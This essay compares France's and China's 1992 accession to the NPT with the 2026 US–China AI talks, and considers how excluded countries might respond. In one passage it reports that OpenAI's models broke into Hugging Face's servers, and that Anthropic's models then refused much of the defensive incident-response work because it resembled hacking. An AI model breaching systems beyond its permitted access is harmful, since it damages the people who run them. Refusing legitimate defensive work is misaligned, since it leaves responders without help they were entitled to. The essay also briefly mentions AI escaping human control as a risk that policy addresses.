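Iraq's nuclear programme is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Mitterrand announced France's decision some weeks before inspectors discovered how advanced the programme was. The Gulf War itself clearly mattered to France, because it prompted both the French and the American arms control plans, and *La politique étrangère de François Mitterrand* (de Montbrial, 2018) places the decision in the war's aftermath. China announced its decision after the discovery. But when Heilmann asked Sha about Iraq's programme 25 years later, Sha could not remember it as an issue and seemed to confuse it with the Israeli bombing of 1981.

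The end of the Cold War did more, especially in China. Chinese officials had long argued that the superpowers should reduce their own arsenals before lecturing anyone else. Sha said they changed their position when they saw Washington and Moscow reaching one agreement after another. The timing supports his account, since the debate in Beijing began around the time of the INF Treaty. In France, the end of the Cold War weakened the case for keeping a distance from two hostile blocs, but it does not explain why Paris was still considering in May 1991 whether to wait until 1994 to join.

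German reunification may have influenced France's decision indirectly, because it made France keener on a common European foreign policy. Being the only Community member outside the NPT was awkward for a government that wanted to lead that policy. French officials had worried a great deal about a German bomb in the 1960s, but France did not have to join the treaty to secure Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons. West Germany had been a member since 1975, and in the settlement of September 1990 the two German states again renounced nuclear weapons for the united country.

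American pressure did more to change China's export rules than to get China to accept the treaty. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985, but Congress attached conditions and it lay dormant. China's nuclear industry therefore had a reason to favour joining the treaty, as membership might help it get American reactor technology. But this incentive had existed for six years before China agreed to join, and the cooperation agreement stayed dormant for years afterwards.

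The Chinese debate was already more than a year old at the time of the Tiananmen killings, but their aftermath probably made a decision easier, because Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power again. Kaifu was the first G7 leader to visit since the killings, Japan supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid, and he had come partly to press China on nuclear proliferation. An announcement during his visit was a simple way to please him.

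France's decision then hastened China's. Paris had not warned Beijing, and its announcement left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. China followed about ten weeks later. Chinese diplomats have said that France affected only the timing, which is believable, since the observers and Zou's article came first. But even if China was bound to join eventually, it could have waited many more years, and being the last one outside gave it a good reason not to.

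The 1995 vote on extending the treaty also mattered to both countries, because only members could take part. At the 1990 review conference, Mexico and other non-aligned countries had said they would link an extension to a ban on all nuclear tests, and France and China were both still testing. Joining gave them a say in a bargain that might affect their own weapons. The US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) welcomed France partly because the United States wanted to make the treaty permanent.

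France's best-documented motives for joining were its isolation in Europe and its wish to shape arms control after the Gulf War. For China, superpower disarmament and the treaty's growing membership had made joining respectable by 1990, and Tiananmen, Japan and France explain the timing of its announcement. Neither government seems to have joined because it had come to see the treaty as fairer.

### Inequality, or their own place in it

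NonProArchive's *France Signed the NPT* gives two reasons for France's long refusal to join, a concern for equity and a desire for an independent foreign policy. The end of the Cold War eased the second concern considerably but not the first, since the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons in 1992 exactly as it had in 1968. Neither France nor China made joining conditional on better terms for those countries.

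The NPT had offered France and China a place in the privileged group from the beginning, but they stayed out for 24 years, which suggests that this was not all they wanted.

In 1968 France and China objected to accepting their rank from Washington and Moscow. Sha came close to saying this when he explained China's attitude. He said other countries had negotiated the treaty without China, before it entered the United Nations, and asked, "Why should we join?" France had turned down its seat at the negotiations, but it also refused to sign the superpowers' text. By the summer of 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart and more than 140 countries had joined the treaty, so a government could now join without seeming to submit to anybody.

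The best defence of both countries is that they had reasonably demanded disarmament before non-proliferation, and disarmament had at last begun. Cabanel told the Senate that START would cut Soviet long-range warheads by 37 per cent and American ones by 19 per cent. The changed political climate also led countries with no privileges to gain from the treaty to join it. Tanzania, which had voted against the treaty in 1968, joined in 1991, as did South Africa, which gave up the bombs it had secretly built. It would be unfair to expect France and China to repeat in 1991 objections they had made in very different circumstances.

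This defence works better for China than for France. In June 1991 France held that the superpowers' arsenals were still far too large for it to join in disarmament, so it can hardly have joined the NPT because they had disarmed enough. The superpowers signed START only eight weeks after Mitterrand's announcement. Cabanel himself thought the recent cuts resulted more from the end of the East–West confrontation than from the NPT, which makes them a poor argument for the treaty.

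After joining, France cut its nuclear forces, while China has expanded its own. In *A Statement by H.E. Joëlle Bourgois* (1998), France's ambassador said that by joining in 1992 and agreeing to the treaty's extension in 1995, her country had accepted a duty to make systematic efforts to reduce nuclear weapons. France was then dismantling all its land-based missiles, 18 in silos and 30 on mobile launchers. It had also stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and was about to take the plants apart. The nuclear share of its defence budget had fallen from 17 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, China has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons in April 2026.

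China faced a more direct test of principle in 1995, when the other four nuclear powers wanted to make the NPT permanent. Critics such as Mexico and Egypt wanted to extend it by at most another 25 years, to keep up the pressure for disarmament. Permanent extension would let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely, which was very much what Beijing had once complained about. By Sha's account, his government decided just before the conference to support a 25-year extension. He was shocked, and persuaded it to drop that position after he arrived in New York.

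Sha gave three arguments for permanent extension. More than 90 countries had already sponsored it, so it had a majority whatever China did. Many of them were poor countries friendly to China, and Beijing did not like to oppose their wishes. Under a fixed term, ambitious governments would also know that they had 25 years to prepare a bomb, and he thought that proliferation was in nobody's interest, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's". Only the last argument depends on China's status as a nuclear-weapon state. But the two-power arrangement had become a five-power one, and China had joined it. Sha recalled that the five nuclear powers met practically every day to speak with one voice, and that developing countries tended to see all five, including China, as "bad guys".

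### India and the cut-off date

India had made much the same complaint as France and China. During the negotiations it joined Brazil in stressing that the treaty would be discriminatory, and asked the nuclear powers to stop making weapons and convert part of their stockpiles to peaceful use. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha suggested the distinction between "vertical" proliferation, in which the nuclear powers enlarge their arsenals, and "horizontal" proliferation, in which new countries get the bomb. Chinese diplomats used this distinction in the 1980s to argue that the superpowers should act first. India, like France, abstained on the treaty in 1968.

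India tested its first device more than seven years after the treaty's cut-off date. It can therefore join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean scrapping its weapons, as South Africa did, and opening all its nuclear plants to inspectors. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto an amendment moving that date later. France and China, by contrast, could drop their objection to the treaty's inequality and keep all their weapons.

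The comparison is imperfect because India has reasons besides fairness for staying out. It has fought wars with China and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt observed that India had become more reluctant after China's first test in 1964 and the death of Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, earlier that year. India also wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which use the same technology as bombs. It might therefore have refused the treaty even if it had cared nothing for equality. Nobody has offered India the status that France and China received, so we don't know whether it would have held to its principle if someone had.

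France and China soon helped to enforce the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states that they had once denounced. Under its export rule of September 1991, France refused India new nuclear contracts unless India opened all its plants to inspection, which France itself did not have to do. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, China chaired a meeting of the foreign ministers of the five nuclear powers. Sha told Heilmann that he drafted the Security Council resolution that followed, which condemned the tests and called on both countries to stop testing and join the NPT.

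The United States later agreed to civil nuclear trade with India anyway, and France and Britain followed. In 2016 Sha complained that this violated the resolution and weakened the treaty, but added that China might one day work with India too.

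## US–China talks on AI and what other governments say about them

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no treaty on AI. They have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious incidents. The American treasury secretary has described an understanding about military AI, but it does not appear in the Chinese accounts of the same meeting. So far, then, other governments have nothing to sign or refuse, and can object only to what the two countries might do later.

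### What Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because they were led by generalist diplomats and White House staff, whose institutions had neither the technical skill to judge frontier models nor authority over them.

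Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and published accounts disagree about the result. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that they had signed nothing. ORF Middle East, the Gulf branch of an Indian think tank, wrote that the two sides had deferred or omitted the main questions about frontier models, including how to test them and what level of risk to allow.

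Neither the US nor the Chinese official text contains an AI safety pact. The White House's initial account, *Fact Sheet* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new trade bodies, but does not mention AI. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, told reporters that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

The reports of guardrails probably come from American officials' spoken remarks. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". He was not careful in describing the talks. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), he also said that controls on chip exports had not come up, and then that they had.

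Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Such a protocol would be a real agreement on frontier AI, but Bessent was describing one he hoped to negotiate. He also said that the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead". As ORF Middle East points out, that lead may shrink or disappear, and American interest in the talks could change with it.

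### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials from both countries had met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. This time both governments published a result, and the two versions, quoted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), nearly match. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another round by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

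The two governments' accounts differ mainly in the name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be careful when only one government reports that the leaders agreed on something.

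In a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident, and that the wider dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings. The September announcements do not define an incident or require a government to report one. They also give other countries no access to the warnings, although an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do damage anywhere.

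Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

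The Chinese government has described the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI "under human control". Xinhua mentions no military agreement in this version or in the longer one it published in Chinese. The two accounts are compatible, since human control would presumably extend to weapons, but so far only the American side has said there was an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

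According to the longer Chinese account, Trump also told Xi that both countries are very strong and should jointly lead and promote world peace and stability. De Gaulle objected for years to the United States sharing such a role with Moscow. But the wording is a Chinese paraphrase, and the remark was about the world in general. On AI, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He is therefore unlikely to write global rules with China soon, though he may change his mind. He and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

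### What a joint agreement could ask of other countries

Many American researchers want the two governments to go further. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the Beijing summit that AI belonged on the agenda because the newest models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the planned talks a significant and neglected outcome. The proposals for what the talks should produce would affect other countries in quite different ways.

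Bessent's protocol would most resemble the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing promised to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, they would have to decide what to do about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Restricting those models could deprive companies and governments in other countries of models they rely on. Bessent did not say he wanted such restrictions, and China would have good reason to resist them, because its developers have built their international position largely on open models.

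In an interview reported by Reuters, Bessent also said that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan's analysts took this as a plan to spread American standards from the bilateral talks to places such as the European Union. If they are right, China would be helping to legitimise its rival's rules rather than ruling jointly with it. Their interpretation also suggests that Chinese scholars are already wary of the role Washington may have in mind for China.

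Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, sets out a more detailed plan in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). He proposes testing every model before release for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would set the standards, and authorised auditors would test models against them and issue certificates. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

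The plan is less neutral on enforcement. MacCarthy suggests that the United States could require cloud providers and sites where developers share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to host foreign open models only if the models had passed American safety certification. He has Chinese models in mind, but the rule would also apply to French or Indian ones. Developers in those countries would need a certificate to reach users through those sites, though their governments might have had no part in setting the test. MacCarthy could answer that a neutral body would write the standards, but much would then depend on who sat on it, and he does not settle that.

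The Asia Society's analysts expect a looser arrangement over the next year or two, with channels between technical experts, political oversight, and small confidence-building measures that begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. They think chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, because neither country wants dangerous capabilities "diffusing to third parties". The same kind of shared interest brought Washington and Moscow together over the NPT. At first, however, the plan would require nothing of other countries. The analysts hope it might eventually provide the foundation for a global organisation.

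These plans mostly deal with testing models and limiting who can get them. None would require other countries to give up building frontier AI, whereas the NPT required most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons.

Washington and Beijing would also struggle to carry out an ambitious agreement at home. The Asia Society's analysts describe a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that knows most about testing frontier models, cannot stop a company from releasing one, and China has no agency with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

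In the summer of 2026, the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. It made this decision alone, without China. MacCarthy calls the ban an effective "kill switch" and thinks it will make other countries reluctant to abandon Chinese models, since American ones "might vanish overnight".

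### Rival clubs and wider forums

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired a disarmament committee. The United States and China have instead been recruiting members for separate organisations, while France and the United Nations have tried to bring countries together on other terms.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Notable absentees | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, launched by the United States in December 2025 | 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands | China | Securing supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
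| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held 6–7 July 2026 | All 193 member states | None, though the United States sent only working-level officials | Discussion, with a second session in New York in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, founded 16 July 2026 | 29 signatories | United States | Cooperation on AI, from headquarters in Shanghai |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | United States, China, Google and Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

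China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Fewer than a sixth of UN member states are founding members. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a commentary in the Washington Examiner, treats the organization as a bid for influence over poorer countries and welcomes the American response.

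Pax Silica has a narrower focus but richer members. Ten members, including the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there supporting AI growth. Both groups deal mostly with trade, technology and investment, and neither asks its members to limit frontier AI.

The two powers sometimes agree in larger meetings. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20, including the United States, China, India and the EU, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. It supports innovation, worker training, technical standards and investment in supply chains, all of which governments can endorse without giving anything up.

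The Paris Call comes closer to the subject of the US–China talks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are among the companies that build the most capable American models, signed it even though the US government stayed out. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Its promise to share alerts about serious incidents overlaps with the channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September. If the companies keep that promise, France and Canada could learn about an American accident without waiting for Washington or Beijing to tell them.

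The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made the broadest proposals. In Geneva in July he called for a global system to govern AI and guaranteed access for developing countries. On 23 November he urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier. Guterres cannot bind any state, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue.

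### Where other governments stand

Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, gave the European Union's view at the Geneva dialogue on 6–7 July. He stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. His worry that governments would do too little to control AI differs from de Gaulle's, which was that two governments would control too much. The EU had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks earlier, so it is hard to describe as neutral between the two powers. It does have its own AI law, though it has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

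France has tried to give itself and others a larger part in discussions of AI. When it hosted the G7 summit of rich democracies at Évian in June, it took the unusual step of inviting the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral AI, and it brought India, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt into the discussions. In November it gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call. France now wants more participants, whereas in the 1960s it wanted a smaller meeting than the superpowers did and left its seat in Geneva empty.

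Canada and France signed the Paris Call, which endorses outside testing and shared warnings, but the United States did not. India and Brazil took part in the discussions at Évian, and India's minister joined the G20 consensus in September. These choices suggest that Canada, India and Brazil want a place in several forums, but do not show how any of them would respond to a finished US–China agreement.

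The sharpest comment from an Indian institution comes from analysts at ORF Middle East, who argue for a "third pole" in AI built on cooperation between India and the Gulf states. They want India and the Gulf states to combine their infrastructure, talent and standards before the balance between Washington and Beijing becomes harder to change. This is weak evidence of official Indian policy, because a think tank can say things that a government hoping for American chips would avoid.

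Russia's position is even less clear. Russian state-owned Sputnik reported Bessent's November speech without criticism. It repeated his claim that the United States and China should show how to combine competition with "responsible leadership", although this left Russia out. Moscow helped run the nuclear order in the 1960s, so it might resent being excluded from a new one, but one short news item is not enough to show whether it does.

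The UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments evidently care more about catching up in AI than about restricting it, and they could be hard to persuade if Washington and Beijing offered them only restrictions.

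### Three different complaints

People who object to the position of the United States and China in AI may be objecting to the two countries' lead, to a rivalry that forces others to take sides, or to the possibility that the two will make rules together for everyone else. Only the last matches the charge of condominium that France and China made against the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

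The complaint about the US and Chinese lead in AI is common and easy to support. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July that the two countries had about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. It argued that other countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops. ORF Middle East calls the pair an "AI duopoly". But the two countries could hold this lead without a new treaty, or even talks, between them.

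The complaint about taking sides concerns the US–China rivalry. MacCarthy reports that the State Department told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese AI models. In November the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The rule is aimed at China but affects data centres in other countries.

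ORF Middle East raises another grievance. India, the Gulf states and several Southeast Asian countries had planned their AI strategies on the assumption that the United States would keep advanced chips from China. Around the time of the Beijing summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Countries that had accepted American conditions in the hope of better access could reasonably ask what they had gained. This deal between the two powers hurt other countries, or at least disappointed them, but it was about trade. Washington has since tightened its controls again, and Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s anyway.

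The charge of condominium, that Washington and Beijing are writing rules for the rest of the world, is much rarer. Viola warned of a race to the bottom, Guterres asked for independent oversight, and the Paris Call promises outside testing, but as reported, none of the three makes that charge. ORF Middle East comes closest when it worries about an "equilibrium" between the two countries. But its main objection to the Beijing summit was that the two leaders had failed to agree on frontier models, leaving the global rules "to be set by default rather than by agreement". De Gaulle and Zhou Enlai, by contrast, complained that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed too much.

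The simplest explanation for other governments' silence is that there is no joint text to criticize. De Gaulle had a treaty to object to in July 1963, whereas today's governments have only a promise to exchange views and a channel for warnings. Some may also want the talks to succeed, because an AI accident or a war between the US and China would hurt them too. Others may be keeping quiet because they depend on American chips or Chinese models. French officials suspected similar caution in 1968, when they thought that many delegations shared their objections but did not dare to voice them.

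Officials from both governments have already used some of the language a critic would need. In May, Bessent spoke of "two AI superpowers", and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) Guo called them the "two leading AI powers". Guo said they needed to work together for the "common welfare of the international community", but he did not say how the rest of that community would take part.

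## Which forms of resistance could be repeated over AI

France and China resisted the nuclear treaties in six ways. They denounced the treaties as a monopoly and proposed more sweeping alternatives. France left its seat at the Geneva disarmament talks empty, and later promised to behave like a member of the NPT without signing it. Both countries built their weapons anyway, and both joined the NPT in 1992 as recognised nuclear powers. These moves depended on conditions that would only partly hold for a country facing a US–China agreement on AI.

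### Denouncing, outbidding and staying away

A government can safely denounce a treaty if its complaint is believable and it needs little from the countries it accuses. A complaint about AI would be believable. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the American research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch's figures by country and finds that the two powers account for nearly all of the computation used to train frontier models.

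Few governments could complain as freely as de Gaulle did, though. France relied on American protection, but the United States could hardly stop protecting France while it defended West Germany next door. By contrast, the United States can cut off access to an AI model in an evening. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., did not explain the security concern in detail, and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch the models off for all its customers, and they stayed off for nearly three weeks.

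*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) points out that a country cannot stockpile this kind of access as it can fuel or weapons. It adds that Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 in a dispute over food standards. A government that has watched all this may well decide not to voice its objections.

Proposing a more sweeping agreement is safer. China risked nothing with its 1963 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, because nobody was going to accept it. A country without frontier AI could, with as little risk, propose a worldwide cap on the largest training runs, or guaranteed access for everyone to the best models. It would probably find more support than China did. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, the African Union and the Association of Southeast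 Asian Nations (ASEAN). The study found that these bodies disagree about methods but largely agree on what AI rules should achieve.

China's record suggests that such a proposal is more likely to be sincere if it would also limit the country making it. On the day of its own first nuclear test, Beijing dropped its demand for an immediate halt to all tests. A French proposal to cap computing power would be more convincing if the cap also applied to Mistral, France's leading AI company. Mistral plans to have one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030, according to VentureBeat, and it trained its newest model on a 10-megawatt cluster.

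Staying away from the talks is the hardest of these three moves to repeat. France could stay away from Geneva at little risk because the NPT's main duties were always going to fall on countries without the bomb. A country that stayed away from talks on AI could be hurt by them. If American websites hosted only certified models, as MacCarthy has suggested, French developers would need a certificate whether or not France had taken part. Turobov argues that influence goes to whoever hosts the meetings, and gives ASEAN as an example of a group that deals with Washington, Beijing and Delhi on its own terms. France seems to have reached the same conclusion, judging by its Paris Call.

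A country's absence from the talks would matter if the United States and China needed that country. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Winter-Levy and Leicht think the United States could not quickly replace it. The Netherlands could therefore make trouble by refusing to attend. Taiwan has at least as much leverage, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). But Beijing would not accept Taiwan's government at the talks, so Taiwan could not protest by staying away.

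### Building anyway

France and China could ignore the LTBT because they already had, or nearly had, the nuclear weapons it was meant to deny them. France had tested eight devices by the time the treaty opened for signature, and China was about fourteen months from its first test. Both could finish developing their weapons with their own materials and engineers. Their goal also stayed the same, because a bomb that could destroy a city in 1968 could still destroy it in 1980.

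France is again one of the countries closest to the leaders. Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, and *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world because of it. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, so anyone can now download the model and run it. The company said that day that Large 4 narrowly led all other open models on an index of coding ability (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). It was still well behind the best closed models, scoring 41 per cent on one test of coding agents, against 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

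South Korea is not far behind. In August its science ministry said that a Korean model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier project, and companies will have to match it. The project is due to begin in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is more modest than catching up with the best American ones.

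France and South Korea can both build good models, but neither can do it without American technology. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres on 3,800 chips from the American company Nvidia. The Korean government will spend more than four fifths of its money for a frontier AI project on 10,000 newer Nvidia chips, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). France made its own plutonium in the 1960s and did not need American permission to use it. Today the United States decides who may buy these chips, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that a shortage has increased that power.

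China's experience shows that this dependence is hard to escape. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that figure could fall to around 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If China struggles to replace Nvidia, France and South Korea are unlikely to succeed.

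The computing power needed to keep up is also growing. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The chips behind Large 4 come to less than 0.1 per cent of that total, even if each is worth three H100s. Stanford HAI estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that stopped buying chips would lose about 97 per cent of its share in three years.

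De Gaulle wanted enough bombs to deter an attack on France, and he wanted France alone to control them. He never aimed to match the superpowers. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that is good enough for essential work and that no foreign government can switch off. Mistral sells its models on this basis. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that once a model's weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

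An incident in July gave this argument some support. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the site's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. These refused much of the work because it looked too much like hacking, so the staff switched to an open Chinese model. In a case like this, a weaker model is more useful than a better one that refuses the work.

But what counts as good enough is less stable in AI than in nuclear deterrence. A small nuclear force can deter a much larger one if a few of its bombs would get through. In AI, a small gap might decide the outcome if one side's models are better at finding software flaws than the other side's are at fixing them. Winter-Levy and Leicht think the value of second-best models depends on whether such gaps matter, and warn that an underfunded national effort could end up in an unprofitable second tier. A country could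 therefore still build its own models anyway as insurance against being cut off, at least while it can get chips, but doing so is much less promising as a way to become an equal.

### Complying without signing, and joining late

France could follow the NPT without signing it because the treaty required little of nuclear powers. Other countries' promises, such as West Germany's renunciation of the bomb, also protected France whether or not it signed.

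A country could do the same with AI rules that required testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. Its companies could run the tests and its government could publish the results without endorsing the two powers that wrote the rules. Turobov uses the term "functional equivalence" for the idea that governments should accept each other's rules when different rules achieve the same result.

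Complying without signing, as France promised to do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, would be much harder if the AI rules restricted open-weight models. Mistral has released open models since 2023, and France would give up far more by promising to stop than it did with its nuclear promise. France could also benefit from a non-nuclear Germany without signing the treaty. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China could reserve the benefits for members by denying chips, certificates or incident warnings to countries that complied but did not sign.

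France and China waited 24 years to join the NPT and could still join as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which no later event could undo. A country's standing in AI depends on its latest model, so a government that turned down a privileged place in 2027 might not be offered one again in 2029. The United States and China could try to fix the ranks permanently, as the NPT did, but a clause that does this is surprisingly hard to write.

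### A cut-off date for frontier states

Suppose that Washington and Beijing adapted the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state:

> A frontier state is one whose developers trained an AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations before 1 January 2025.

Frontier states could keep training models of this size, while other members would need permission and would have to admit inspectors. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the number of operations used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do. Governments have already used such thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that need extra scrutiny, and an American rule, since withdrawn, used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

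Epoch AI has listed 33 models up to about mid-2025 that it believes were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The list and the models' release dates together show who would qualify under different versions of the clause.

| Operations | Cut-off date | Frontier states |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1 January 2024 | United States |
| 10²⁵ | 1 January 2025 | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
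| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 January 2025 | United States, China |
| 10²⁶ | 1 July 2025 | United States |

China would refuse to sign a version that left it out. The clause as drafted includes China, but it also includes France, because of two Mistral models, and Saudi Arabia, because of a model from the oil company Aramco. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ operations would leave only the United States and China. China would qualify through a single model, GLM-4-Plus, which Epoch puts at 3.6 × 10²⁵. The largest French model on the list, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, would fall below the threshold.

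This difference is too small to support a distinction in law. The Chinese figure is only 1.7 times the French one, and Epoch inferred it from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also lists 22 other models that may have passed 10²⁵, so more countries might qualify if the developers opened their records.

The countries left out would have different complaints:

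- **France** could say that the authors had chosen a threshold just above its best model, after training their own. De Gaulle made nearly the same argument about the test ban, but France would now be on the wrong side of the line.
- **Saudi Arabia** could say that it started late partly because it needed American licences to buy chips. The United States would be penalising it for a delay that American rules had helped to cause.
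- **South Korea** could point out that its government already calls it one of the world's three leading AI powers, and that its frontier project is due to begin in March 2027. A cut-off date in the past would shut it out before it had a chance to try.
- **Britain** could claim Google's Gemini models, because Google DeepMind, which builds them, has its head office in London. Poleg's chart divides a multinational model equally between the countries involved, but a treaty can hardly make Britain half a frontier state.
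- **India** would miss a cut-off date for the second time. It could say that the great powers have a habit of closing the door just before it arrives.

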